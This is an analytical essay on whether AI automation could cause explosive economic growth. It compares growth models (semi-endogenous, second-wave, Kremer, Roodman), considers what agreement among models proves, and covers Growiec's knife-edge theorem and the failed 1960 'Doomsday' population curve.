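In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) objected to treating agreement among models as evidence that their shared conclusion is true. If we know that one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply must be true. But if all of them are false, it is unclear why we should trust their shared conclusion more than the models themselves. The models may agree because they share some feature that the world lacks. This is a serious problem for growth theory, since no economist believes that any of its models is exactly true.

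*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), by Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni, offers a more limited defence. The paper distinguishes the assumptions that describe a model's main mechanism from those that economists add to make the mathematics solvable. Economists often find it hard to tell which assumptions produce a result, but they can replace the convenient ones and check whether the result survives. If it does, they can be more confident that the mechanism is responsible, though they still need other evidence that the mechanism exists.

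For explosive growth, the main mechanism is that machines do people's work and investment produces more machines. The 2023 and 2025 versions of Trammell and Korinek's survey contain enough variations to show which other assumptions matter:

| Change to the model | What happens once machines can replace workers |
|---|---|
| Households decide how much to save, instead of saving a fixed share | Growth still accelerates in most cases |
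| Machines replace workers easily but not perfectly | Growth still accelerates |
| Technology improves at a set rate instead of responding to research | Growth still accelerates, without a singularity |
| Land earns 5% of income, and technology responds to research | Growth still accelerates |
| Land earns 5% of income, and technology improves at a set rate | Growth is steady but more than ten times as fast |
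| Nothing can replace natural resources well | Growth accelerates for a time and may then slow |
| Robots are poor at building robots | Output rises to a higher ceiling |
| All saving comes out of wages | Output can fall |
| Companies innovate only if they can profit before others overtake them | Growth may not accelerate |

The result holds under several changes that could have overturned it. For example, it does not depend on a fixed saving rate. Trammell and Korinek work through the saving decision of an investor who earns the return on machines. As machines improve, that return rises so fast that consumption still grows at an accelerating rate, even though people who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today. The acceleration stops only if people's willingness to postpone consumption falls quickly enough as they get richer.

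In a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, a robot can fully replace a person in making goods but only partly in building robots. The outcome depends on whether a robot building robots, with plenty of equipment, can produce more than one robot's worth of labour. If it can, robots multiply and growth continues for as long as people keep investing. Otherwise, people remain the scarce input in building robots, and output stops growing once it reaches a higher level. A forecaster who assumes that AI can do "all tasks" therefore has to include building robots, and assume that AI does it efficiently.

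Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff describe an economy that becomes poorer when robots improve. People work when they are young and save half their wages. When they are old, they live off those savings, including the machines. Better robots raise output at first but lower the wages of the young, who then save less. The next generation therefore has less equipment to work with, and output ends up lower than before.

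A count of models gives this model the same weight as one that predicts an explosion. It deserves much less, because the decline it predicts depends on workers doing the saving. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages currently save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital. If so, moving income from workers to the owners of machines would raise investment. A government could also prevent the decline by subsidising investment.

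The argument about innovation is harder to dismiss. A company that invents a better process profits from it only until a competitor invents a better one. If AI sped up research enormously, each invention would earn money for a shorter time, and companies would have less reason to pay for research. Many models of this kind already treat machines and other purchased inputs as the only inputs to research, so in effect they describe fully automated research, and growth in them stays steady. Trammell and Korinek therefore list the effect of automated research in these models as ambiguous. The models don't rule out an explosion, because accelerating growth could still come from machines that build machines. But their results differ from those of the semi-endogenous models for a reason unrelated to the value of r, so comparing the two kinds of model tests something that varying r again would not.

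### Two routes to the same result

The most useful agreement in the survey is that two different mechanisms can speed up growth. When machines can replace workers in production, they can reproduce themselves, and growth speeds up even without research, provided that machines keep improving for some other reason. When machines can replace researchers, they can improve themselves, and growth may accelerate even if production still needs people.

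A mistake about one mechanism doesn't necessarily affect the other. If ideas became much harder to find than Bloom and colleagues estimated, research would add little, but cheap machines could still multiply. Likewise, crowding could make extra machines less useful without making ideas any harder to find. Two models that rely on different mechanisms therefore support the conditional claim more strongly than twenty that all rely on the condition α + r > 1.

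The two mechanisms are still not fully independent. Trammell and Korinek think the research mechanism would probably not cause an explosion on its own at Bloom and colleagues' estimate of r, although they give several reasons why r might be higher for machines. Both mechanisms also require AI that replaces people in a wide range of work, and almost all the models assume that doubling the number of machines and workers doubles output. Few include regulation or the time it takes to build things. Because these features hardly vary from model to model, agreement among the models cannot show that their results would hold under different assumptions.

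### When agreement should change someone's mind

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem for longer, since they also rely on many models of a system that nobody can run twice. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) asked when agreement among models should make scientists more confident in a prediction. One of her answers, based on probability theory, is that agreement is evidence for a prediction if the models are more likely to agree when the prediction is true than when it is false.

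Parker concluded that the usual arguments do not establish this for climate models. Research groups build their models separately, but they borrow from one another and leave out some of the same processes. Nobody designed the collection of models to cover the full range of possibilities. She did not conclude that the predictions were wrong, and scientists have other grounds for many of them, including well-tested physics. Growth economists have far less such support for predictions about an economy without human labour.

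Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose someone gives explosive growth a probability of 30% if AI replaces labour, and then learns that nearly all the models predict it. If it really would happen, the chance of such agreement is, say, 95%. If some bottleneck would in fact prevent it, the chance of agreement depends on whether the models would have included that bottleneck:

| Chance that the models agree even though growth would not explode | Probability of an explosion after learning that they agree |
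|---|---|
| 80%, because nearly all of them leave out the bottleneck | 34% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 20%, because most of them would have included it | 67% |

The last row is closer to the truth for bottlenecks that economists often model, such as land or falling returns to research, and the models' agreement is evidence that those bottlenecks would not prevent an explosion. The first row is closer for licensing rules, slow experiments or the many small obstacles that Clancy worries about. Learning that the models agree should therefore considerably raise the estimated chance of an explosion for someone whose main doubt is that ideas are getting harder to find, but barely change it for someone who doubts that the economy could reorganise itself that fast.

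### What model averaging would need

Economists have already tried weighting models instead of counting them in research on why some countries grow faster than others. There were dozens of candidate explanations, from schooling to religion to distance from the equator, and the result for any one of them depended on which others a researcher included. Carmen Fernández, Eduardo Ley and Mark Steel (2001), in *Model Uncertainty in Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, considered 41 candidates, which can be combined in about two trillion ways.

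They used Bayesian model averaging, which applies the weighting formula above and sets the weights using data. Each model starts with a prior weight, which rises if the model gave a high probability to the data later observed and falls if it did not. A model with many adjustable parts spreads its probability over more possible outcomes, so it gains less weight from fitting the data well. In *Determinants of Long-Term Growth* (2004), Xavier Sala-i-Martin, Gernot Doppelhofer and Ronald Miller used a related method on 67 candidate variables and found that 18 had a robust connection with growth.

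These methods can run into the problem of the ninety variants. If every combination of variables starts with the same weight, a theory starts with more weight when economists have thought of many similar ways to measure it. In *Are Any Growth Theories Robust?*, Steven Durlauf, Andros Kourtellos and Chih Ming Tan (2008) dealt with this by dividing the prior weight first among theories and then among the variables that represent each theory, so a theory with ten similar measures starts with no more weight than a theory with one.

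The same rule would work for models of AI and growth. One could give one weight each to the α + r mechanism, machines that build machines, weak links and incentives for innovation, then divide each weight among the variants. But the second step, in which data change the weights, would accomplish little. Researchers can compare countries that differ in schooling and religion, but no country has yet replaced its workers with machines.

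Data on past growth cannot replace that comparison when rival models imply the same past growth. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of continued past trends, for example, income follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether growth eventually explodes or falls to a low rate. Growth data from those years would barely change the weight given to each outcome.

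## How to choose among growth theories that fit the same past

Economists have several theories of why output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century. Each can reproduce that figure, so economists can't tell from the growth record alone which is right. But the theories predict different outcomes when an economy gets many more researchers, which AI might supply.

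Suppose technology improves by 1% a year, and AI then adds the equivalent of 99 researchers for every human one. In Romer's model, technology would improve by 100% a year from then on. In Charles Jones's semi-endogenous model, with r at one third, technology would end up 4.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, and its growth would then return to 1% as long as research effort kept growing at its old rate. In the "second-wave" models, a growing range of products would eventually absorb the extra research, and growth would also return to 1%.

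### Where each theory gets its steady growth

In the equation dY/dt = Y^(1+b), growth is exponential only if b is exactly zero. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, notes that economists have used many different quantities as Y. It is physical capital in the AK model, people's skills in Robert Lucas's model, technology in Romer's, and the number of people in the semi-endogenous model. In every case, the quantity has to grow at a rate exactly proportional to its own size. The objection that nobody has a good reason for this exact proportion is called the linearity critique. Solow, quoted by Davidson, wrote of the AK model that only a believer in the tooth fairy could "expect that kind of luck".

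Romer's model needs β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, to be zero. Past discoveries make research easier, as the internet did, but researchers also use up the easy discoveries first. β is zero only if these two effects cancel exactly. Davidson considers this unlikely, like an even match between a tennis player with a broken arm and one with a broken leg.

Jones lets β take any value above zero, and growth is then steady if the number of researchers rises by a steady percentage. The model still needs something to grow in exact proportion to its size, but Jones thinks this assumption suits population better than ideas, because people "reproduce in proportion to their number". Growiec reports that Solow doubted this assumption too, since birth rates probably depend on how large the population already is, and in rich societies they are a social matter. The United Nations expects population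 growth to slow considerably this century, and in Jones's model economic growth would slow with it.

The second-wave models started from the ship historian Seabury Gilfillan's observation that the same problem can be solved in many ways. James Watt had invented a mechanism to guide a piston rod, and Gilfillan found in a 1901 book twenty ways to do the same job. *Growth without Scale Effects* (Young 1998) turned this observation into a theory of growth. A larger population supports more solutions to the same problem, and each has to be improved separately, so research effort can rise without any one product improving faster.

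In Young's model, making a product q times as good as the previous version costs f e^(μq) in labour, where f and μ are constants. Raising q by 1% therefore raises the cost by μq%. It also raises sales by (ε−1)%, where ε measures how readily buyers switch between products. New firms enter until profits are zero, and at that point the two percentages have to be equal, so

q = (ε − 1)/μ

When ε is 3 and μ is 1, each new version doubles quality. The formula does not include population size, because a bigger market attracts more firms without changing each firm's incentive to do research.

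Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and others built related models. In the common form that Davidson sets out, steady growth requires the number of products to rise exactly in proportion to the population and β to be exactly zero for each product.

### What the research record can settle

The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the main rich countries rose several-fold in the decades after World War II, while productivity growth stayed level or fell. In Romer's model, growth should have risen several-fold too, so this is strong evidence against his model. The same evidence does not help us choose between Jones's model and Young's, because both economists designed their models to explain it.

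Bloom and colleagues later found that research was becoming less productive even within individual products, which the second-wave models had not predicted. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile this finding with those models. In its model, a firm improves its product until it runs out of ideas, and then a newcomer replaces it with a product that still has room for improvement. The paper gives the example of cameras. Makers had refined film cameras about as far as they could when digital cameras opened up new things to improve, such as sensors and software. In the model, ideas get harder to find for every product, yet growth across the economy stays steady.

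The result depends on two assumptions: that new products start at a fixed fraction of the current average quality, and that the cost of launching one rises in line with wages. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that without the first assumption, the model becomes semi-endogenous again. They support the second by citing evidence that the number of American firms has risen with the population, while the number of research workers per firm has stayed roughly stable.

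The two families of models now differ most clearly in how population growth affects income growth. In a semi-endogenous model, growth in income per person would eventually stop if the population stopped growing. When Aghion and colleagues cut population growth from 1% to zero in their model, growth in income per person falls only from 2% to 1.78%. Growth falls by a third of a percentage point because the range of products stops expanding, but recovers about a tenth of a point because fewer new products start out below average quality.

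Semi-endogenous models also have trouble explaining why growth has been so steady. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) cites Jones's calculation that population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth over the past 75 years. The rest came from better education, better use of people's talents and a rising share of workers in research, none of which can continue forever. The models can therefore explain why there was growth, but its steadiness is largely a coincidence, because several temporary gains had to add up to about the same total decade after decade. Davidson treats the combination of slowing population growth and steady income growth as only weak evidence against these models, since the temporary gains could have filled the gap. Even so, relying on this coincidence costs the models some of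 their advantage over theories that depend on a parameter having an exact value.

Direct estimates of β also conflict. Bloom and colleagues put it at about 3. James Ang and Jakob Madsen, using data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010, got about 0.02 after allowing for growing product variety. A third team found values slightly below zero. According to Almeida and colleagues, studies like Ang and Madsen's use population as a stand-in for product variety. Such studies cannot separate the effect of product variety from that of anything else that grows with population. For example, some economists have proposed, as a separate explanation, that larger economies put more effort into fighting over existing profits.

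Davidson puts about 75% on the semi-endogenous explanation partly because he finds its exact assumption the least troubling, since population grew at a roughly constant percentage rate for much of the past century. He adds that if β drifted anywhere between 0 and 4, growth would only speed up or slow down somewhat. In Romer's model, any lasting departure from zero eventually leads to an explosion or a standstill. These are good reasons to rank the semi-endogenous model first, but 75% looks high given how much the direct estimates disagree.

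### What Growiec proved

In 2007 Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of growth models can produce steady exponential growth only under a knife-edge condition. His 2010 paper extends the result to any growth pattern the modeller fixes in advance, such as growth that levels off in an S-shaped curve, fades at a set rate, or accelerates along a given path.

Growiec calls a condition a knife-edge if the set of parameter values that satisfy it has an empty interior, which means that an arbitrarily small change in those values can break the condition. Similarly, a border on a map has length but no area, so an arbitrarily small step is enough to leave it.

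Every model that produces the required pattern has other models arbitrarily close to it that do not produce the same path. To prove this, we can write the model as an equation F = 0, where F combines the economy's variables with their rates of change. If the economy follows the pattern, F is zero at every date. If we add a tiny number to F, the left-hand side equals that number on the old path instead of zero, so the path no longer solves the model. The number can be as small as we like, so the new model can be as close as we like to the original.

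Growiec proves that one can add a parameter to any model in which something grows without limit, so that a tiny change in that parameter either stops growth or makes output infinite at a finite date. He concludes that exponential growth is not special in this respect.

### Is steady growth therefore temporary?

Davidson argues that if theorists cannot explain steady growth without assuming arbitrary exact values, it may be only a phase, perhaps a transition from past acceleration to future slowdown or a pause in the acceleration. He does not base this on the theorem alone, and he still puts the chance that steady growth lasts until 2100 at about 20% in one passage and about 25% in another.

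Growiec's later theorem weakens the argument because it counts equally against every exact forecast, and so gives no reason to prefer one over another. Acceleration along the curve that Roodman fitted to world output also requires a knife-edge condition, as does a slowdown along any particular curve.

Nor does a forecast for 2100 have to be exact. If the number of researchers is fixed and technology starts out growing at a rate g, then after t years it grows at g/(1 + βgt). Starting from 2%, the result after a century is:

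| β | Growth after 100 years |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

Growth stays between 1% and 3% all century if β is between −0.17 and 0.5, so roughly steady growth over that period doesn't require a knife-edge value of β. At −0.1, growth does eventually explode in the model, but only after 500 years. The argument that steady growth must be temporary is therefore sound for the very distant future but weak for this century. A better reason to expect a slowdown without AI is that Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β is far outside this range and population growth is falling.

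Some knife-edges are harmless. Davidson gives the example of a thermostat, which brings a room back to a set temperature. Under the theorem it still has a knife-edge, because one can add a term to its equation that has to be exactly zero. An exact value may also have a good explanation, such as the copying argument for constant returns to scale. Growiec told Davidson that he agreed the theorem does not make every knife-edge a problem.

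The reviewer who asked how many refrigerators people would want also defended semi-endogenous models. In these models, he wrote, productivity growth depends on the number of researchers, and the theory doesn't need that number to grow exponentially. If population growth slows, the models predict slower productivity growth, which he thought consistent with what has happened so far. He is right that the theory doesn't require a particular population path, but his defence means that the theory is not itself a reason to expect steady growth.

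He also compared economies to his daughter, who tripled her weight in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed barely over 100. The hormones that stop a child's growth have to reach certain levels at the right time, so a biological model also looks like a knife-edge, yet it predicts adult weight far better than extrapolation does. The example works because the body regulates its own growth. To apply it to an economy, one would have to find something that regulates economic growth.

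### Could markets keep growth steady?

In *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020), Peretto proposes that competition keeps growth from accelerating. Davidson explains that improving a firm's technology has increasing returns in this model, but people keep founding new firms as long as it is profitable, which spreads research thinly enough to cancel the acceleration.

Davidson suspects that the model still depends on an exact value in the fixed cost of running a firm, which it sets in proportion to the firm's level of technology, Z. Peretto confirmed to him that growth would not be exponential if the cost rose with Z^0.9 instead. Growiec also believed that the model must contain a knife-edge somewhere. Davidson allows that this one may be harmless, because with any other exponent fixed costs might eventually make up either none or all of a firm's costs. But that would take a very long time. If technology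 grew by 2% a year and other costs rose in proportion to it, an exponent of 0.9 would lower the ratio of fixed to other costs by only about 18% in a century, which could easily go unnoticed in firms' accounts.

Davidson's objection that markets are becoming more concentrated is not decisive either. A few companies can dominate search engines or meat packing while the total number of firms keeps rising, and one company can sell many products. His other objection, that output in the model would become infinite if a government banned new firms, also applies to many other growth models.

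Philip Trammell, who wrote the survey of AI and growth with Korinek, found a worse problem with almost all second-wave models in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* (2025). Taken literally, they imply that a country could make its output infinite in as short a time as it liked by dropping products quickly enough. In these models, each product improves exponentially with a fixed number of researchers. If the economy kept cutting the number of products, each remaining one would get more and more researchers and improve faster and faster. The models also assume that a large enough quantity of the remaining products can make up for the missing ones.

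Real economies could not move researchers that fast. But even a slower version of the policy would bring enormous gains, and Trammell finds it implausible that no country, company or charity has noticed. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper that makes the same kind of argument, estimates that under standard assumptions, returning permanently to the product variety of early modern times would be worth as much as a hundredfold rise in the level of consumption. The paper concludes that the growing variety of products is probably not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate.

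The fault may instead lie in the models' assumption about what people want, since no quantity of candles makes up for a lack of antibiotics. When a reader asked whether different preferences could save the models, Trammell replied that they might, but that the modeller would probably have to choose them in just the right way. The original complaint would then apply to the choice of preferences.

Young's own model avoids the problem because research on a single product has severely diminishing returns. In the example with μ at 1, a firm that spent a hundred times as much on a new version would make it 6.6 times as good as the last one instead of twice as good. Measured as a growth rate, that is less than three times the progress, so concentrating research on fewer products would gain little. The 2026 working paper calls returns this poor "empirically questionable", and adds that assuming them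 almost rules out any effect of population on growth from the start.

### What automation does in each theory

Trammell's main purpose was to find out what full automation would do if the second-wave theorists were right. The answer depends on which way out of the product problem one accepts:

| Theory | Growth once machines can do all the work |
|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous | Accelerates towards a singularity, and may start to do so before automation is complete |
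| Second-wave, with severely diminishing returns to research on each product | Rises without limit, but perhaps slowly, and output stays finite |
| Second-wave, with research wastefully spread over too many products | Becomes extremely fast once automated researchers coordinate, even if they cannot build anything |

The middle case assumes there is a maximum rate at which production methods can improve, since no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Robots would still build more robots, and better methods would let them do it faster each year. If the stock of robots grew by 10% a year at first and efficiency improved by at most 2% a year, the stock's growth rate would take about 55 years to reach 30%.

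In the last case, automated researchers wouldn't need to be smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago, as long as they stopped reinventing one another's products. Trammell considers this case much less plausible because it would mean the economy has wasted most of its research all along.

Growth speeds up in all three cases, so the choice of theory affects how fast a fully automated economy grows more than whether its growth accelerates. The choice matters more when AI only assists researchers. Almeida and colleagues modelled AI as an aid to research and found that growth would explode only under "very specific and perhaps unlikely" combinations of parameter values. They excluded AI that could do everything people do, which they regarded as science fiction, so their simulations do not test the claim about full automation.

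Trammell thinks rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher. He worries that people who forecast the effects of AI have used the semi-endogenous model almost exclusively, partly because its main proponent, Jones, happens to be interested in AI and several of the forecasters, including Trammell, happen to find it convincing. Many growth theorists prefer the second-wave approach. Trammell suspects it has less support than it appears to from their papers, because people who think Jones solved the problem in 1995 have less reason to keep working on it.

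### How to judge a theory of growth

A theory deserves more credit for fitting facts that its inventor did not have in mind. All the surviving theories fit the combination of rising research and steady growth, but economists designed them to. The later finding that research productivity falls within individual products favoured Jones's model over the original second-wave models. Aghion and colleagues built their model to match that finding, so the match does not count as a successful prediction. Their model also predicts how a firm's sales and workforce change as it ages, which researchers could check against company records.

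Slowing population growth provides another way to test the theories. One semi-endogenous projection that Davidson cites has income per person growing by an average of 0.45% a year until 2100. Aghion and colleagues' model has it growing by 1.78% a year even with no population growth. Economists could see a gap that large within a few decades, unless AI changes the pace of research first.

The mechanism must also still work after the change being forecast. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, faster growth leads parents to have fewer children, which slows research and brings growth back down. Even if this explains past growth, it would not limit the number of robots. The research equation in the semi-endogenous model does not require researchers to be human, but economists have estimated r only for human researchers.

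For the second-wave models, the answer depends on whether machines could launch new products as well as do research. If they could, the number of products would grow with the number of machines and keep absorbing the extra research. If each launch still took scarce human effort, too few new products would appear to absorb it. Research per product would then rise, which Aghion and colleagues note leads to explosive growth in their model.

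A growth theory is better if it depends on fewer exact parameter values, but Growiec's theorem means we can't require that it depend on none. A more useful test is how soon a forecast fails when a value is slightly wrong. If population grows by 0.9% a year instead of 1%, long-run growth in the semi-endogenous model falls by only a tenth. The prediction that a fully automated economy would accelerate also does well on this test, since it holds for a wide range of α and r. The predicted date at which growth passes 30% is much more sensitive to small errors.

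Finally, a forecaster should report results under rival theories, including those that seem less likely. Someone who shares Davidson's 75% confidence in the semi-endogenous account still has to say what happens if that account is wrong. If machines could do all the work by 2045, the robot stock in the example with 2% efficiency gains would not reach 30% growth until around 2100, the end of the period Davidson considered.

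## Whether to start from recent steady growth or long-run acceleration

A forecaster who distrusts all the growth theories can extrapolate from history instead, but two historical records lead to very different forecasts. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with no sign of speeding up. Growth in GWP, by contrast, has accelerated over the millennia. In the estimates that Roodman used, it first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

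Extending recent steady growth to 2100 gives annual growth of 2% or 3%, while extending the long-run acceleration gives 30% within a few decades. The choice between them largely determines a forecaster's prior, the probability they give to explosive growth before considering any argument about AI.

The two records are consistent about the past, and only their extrapolations conflict. The recent record measures income per person in the leading countries, while the long-run record measures total output and so includes population growth and poorer countries catching up. Davidson would give weight to both, relying more on the recent record for the next few decades, because its data are better, and increasingly on the long-run record for more distant dates.

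However, growth has already fallen short of the simplest extrapolation of the long-run trend. The first tenfold rise in growth took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, or 8% as long. If the third had taken 8% as long as the second, growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. Anyone using the long-run record therefore has to explain both why growth accelerated and why it stopped accelerating.

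### Kremer's explanation of the acceleration

Michael Kremer's 1993 model explains the acceleration with two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that when people produce more food, the population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence level. The second is that every person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, so a larger population makes more inventions.

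Suppose land has an exponent of one third in production and labour has two thirds. Output per person is then proportional to A/L^(1/3), where A is technology and L is population. If output per person always returns to the same level, L^(1/3) has to rise in step with A, so each 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. If the growth rate of technology is also proportional to the number of people, then

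growth rate of population = constant × L

This is the equation for accelerating growth with b equal to 1. Each time the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too.

Kremer tested the idea on five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another by about 10,000 BCE. These were Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island near Tasmania. All five began with hunter-gatherers. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as they had by initial population, with the most populous becoming the most advanced. Because the regions could not copy one another's inventions, this is close to the test that growth economists usually lack.

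Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match would be unlikely by chance. But the regions with more people also had more land and more kinds of plants and animals. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had better species to domesticate than Australia, which might explain why farming began there and not in Australia. The test also compares levels of technology at one date, so it doesn't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or how strong the feedback was. A semi-endogenous model would predict the same ranking.

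World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, but the simple version of Kremer's model implies it should have kept rising. Later in the same paper, Kremer let birth rates fall once people became rich enough. The extended model fits modern history better, but it no longer predicts an explosion unless something other than people can do the work.

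### Roodman's fitted curve

Roodman modelled only gross world product (GWP), without population or technology. Growth in his model depends on the current size of the economy, a constant that accounts for depreciation and other steady influences, and a random shock. For example, an epidemic could have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. In the model, the actual history of GWP is one of many that could have happened, and Roodman looked for the parameter values that make it most probable.

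Most of the historical data lie close to the middle of the range that Roodman's fitted model predicts. Run forward from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of 30% growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. It gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. That probability is unreasonably low because it accounts only for the random shocks in the model and not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

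There is already good evidence that it is wrong about recent decades. GWP growth has been slower since 1960 than the fit implies. According to Davidson, models of this kind typically imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year, while the actual average over the 20 years before his report was about 3.5%. The difference matters a great deal for the date. With b at Roodman's estimate of 0.55 and no random shocks, the time to reach 30% is:

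| Growth in 2020 | Years until growth reaches 30% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20 | 2040 |
| 3.5% | 46 | 2066 |
| 2% | 85 | 2105 |

Halving the starting growth rate more than doubles the wait for explosive growth, because the first doublings of the rate are the slowest. Davidson built a different model that starts from the actual rate of 3.5%, and this delays explosive growth by about 40 years. He trusts it more than Roodman's model as an extrapolation from history alone.

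The predicted date also depends on where the data begin. Davidson refitted Roodman's model to progressively shorter histories, and every fit eventually produced explosive growth. When the data began in 1300 or earlier, the probability of an explosion by 2100 was above 50%, but later starting dates moved the median predicted date further into the future. Choosing a prior therefore partly means choosing how much history to include.

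Roodman's equation arrives at the year 2043 by treating the feedback in which more output supports more people, who produce more ideas, as if it had never stopped. AI might restart that feedback at any date or not at all, so 2043 is not a forecast of when AI will arrive. If AI does replace workers, the long record is a reason to expect growth to accelerate, but we can't use it to predict when the acceleration would begin.

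### A fitted curve that reached its deadline

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation in which world population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. Their forecast is a useful warning because the curve fitted past population extremely well and kept fitting for more than thirty years after publication.

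Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded. The three researchers argued that humans were different because they could communicate. More people could form better coalitions against nature, so they let the growth rate rise with population:

growth rate of population = a × N^(1/k)

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted a growth model to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had a k of 0.99, which means a b of 1.01, almost the same as in Kremer's model. In that fit, population becomes infinite in 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The exact date in the title comes from converting the decimal .87 into a day of the year.

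The fit was good partly because the feedback between population and ideas was real for most of those two thousand years. It was also good because the researchers could choose the doomsday date that made the data fall on a straight line on logarithmic scales. Other dates work nearly as well. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the equation, finds a reasonably good fit with doomsday around 2100 and a k of 1.17.

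The researchers also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These results show only that the same pattern had held from Charlemagne's time to 1958. Extended backwards, the curve puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The next table compares the curve with rounded modern estimates of world population.

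| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.8 billion | 16% | 1.0% |

People who checked the forecast against total population repeatedly found it on course. A publication list by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby includes a 1975 article in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. But the growth rate had fallen below the curve's by 1975. Total population stayed above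 the curve for another two decades because fast growth in the 1960s had put it ahead.

The equation failed because birth rates fell, so higher output no longer led to faster population growth. Data from the earlier period could not have shown that this would happen. Von Foerster also did not expect the equation to hold indefinitely. Time magazine reported in 1960 that he did not really believe in an infinite population, and the paper called for birth control.

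World output is growing at about half the rate that Roodman's fit implies, just as population in the early 1990s was growing at about half the rate that von Foerster's curve required. When Roodman moves all the historical estimates to the top or bottom of their plausible ranges, the median date shifts by less than five years. Like the calculation about Charlemagne, this shows that errors in the data matter little, but not that the relationship behind the data will last.

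### Smooth acceleration or a few steps

Kremer and Roodman both treat the acceleration as one continuous process. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, thinks the evidence fits a slow step better. Davidson describes this step as a rise in the growth rate between about 1500 and 1900, with roughly constant growth before and after. There was probably an earlier step around 10,000 BCE, when people began to farm. Garfinkel also argues that new ideas were not the main cause of growth before the Industrial Revolution, which would remove the mechanism Kremer relies on.

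Most economic papers on very long-run growth also describe a change of regime around the Industrial Revolution, for example from farming, where land is scarce, to manufacturing, where it matters less. Roodman's own results give this view some support, since growth in that period was faster than his model predicts.

Better data might settle the matter, but there are no measurements of output from ancient times, and estimates for dates before about 1500 are very uncertain. Davidson thinks growth could have been flat from 5000 BCE to 1600. His brief test found signs of acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel's longer analysis did not.

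We can still be sure that growth was once much slower. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Lant Pritchett's point that people cannot live below a minimum level of consumption. Jones puts American income at about 100 times that minimum. If it had always grown by 2% a year, Americans would have been at the edge of starvation in about 1793, and everyone before them would have starved. So even with poor data, we know fairly well how much growth has increased, but not what path the increase took.

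A step-change view makes an explosion by 2100 less likely than Roodman's curve does, but how much less depends on whether the chance of a step is estimated per year or per doubling of output. There have been two steps in 12,000 years, so if a step is equally likely in any year, the chance that another begins before 2100 is only about 1%. But steps may depend on how much the economy grows rather than on how many years pass. World output has doubled perhaps 16 times since farming began, or eight times per step. At 3% growth, it would double about three more times in the 74 years to 2100, as much growth as 7,400 years at 0.03% would produce. This method puts the chance of another step at about 30%, though two steps are far too few to support either estimate.

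Robin Hanson modelled two million years of output as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. Roodman reports that Hanson expected output in the next mode to double in days. If growth comes in steps like these, we should expect a long period of steady growth between them, so the steady growth since 1870 is weak evidence that there will be no more steps. To rule out another, one would need to explain what caused the earlier ones and why that cause has gone.

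### Ratios or differences

Davidson points out that growth has already risen tenfold twice, from 0.03% to 0.3% and from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise would have precedents. Benjamin Jones thinks this argument is weak because the ratio depends so much on the starting figure. If growth was once 0.1%, it has risen thirtyfold, and if it was once zero, it has risen infinitely, but that wouldn't show that infinite growth is possible. He prefers to measure the rise in percentage points, which is about three whatever the exact ancient rate was. Growth has never jumped by anything like 30 points.

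Jones also calculates that growth of 30% a year for 25 years would multiply income per person by about 1,000 (more precisely, about 700). All the progress in human history has raised American income to only about 100 times the minimum for survival.

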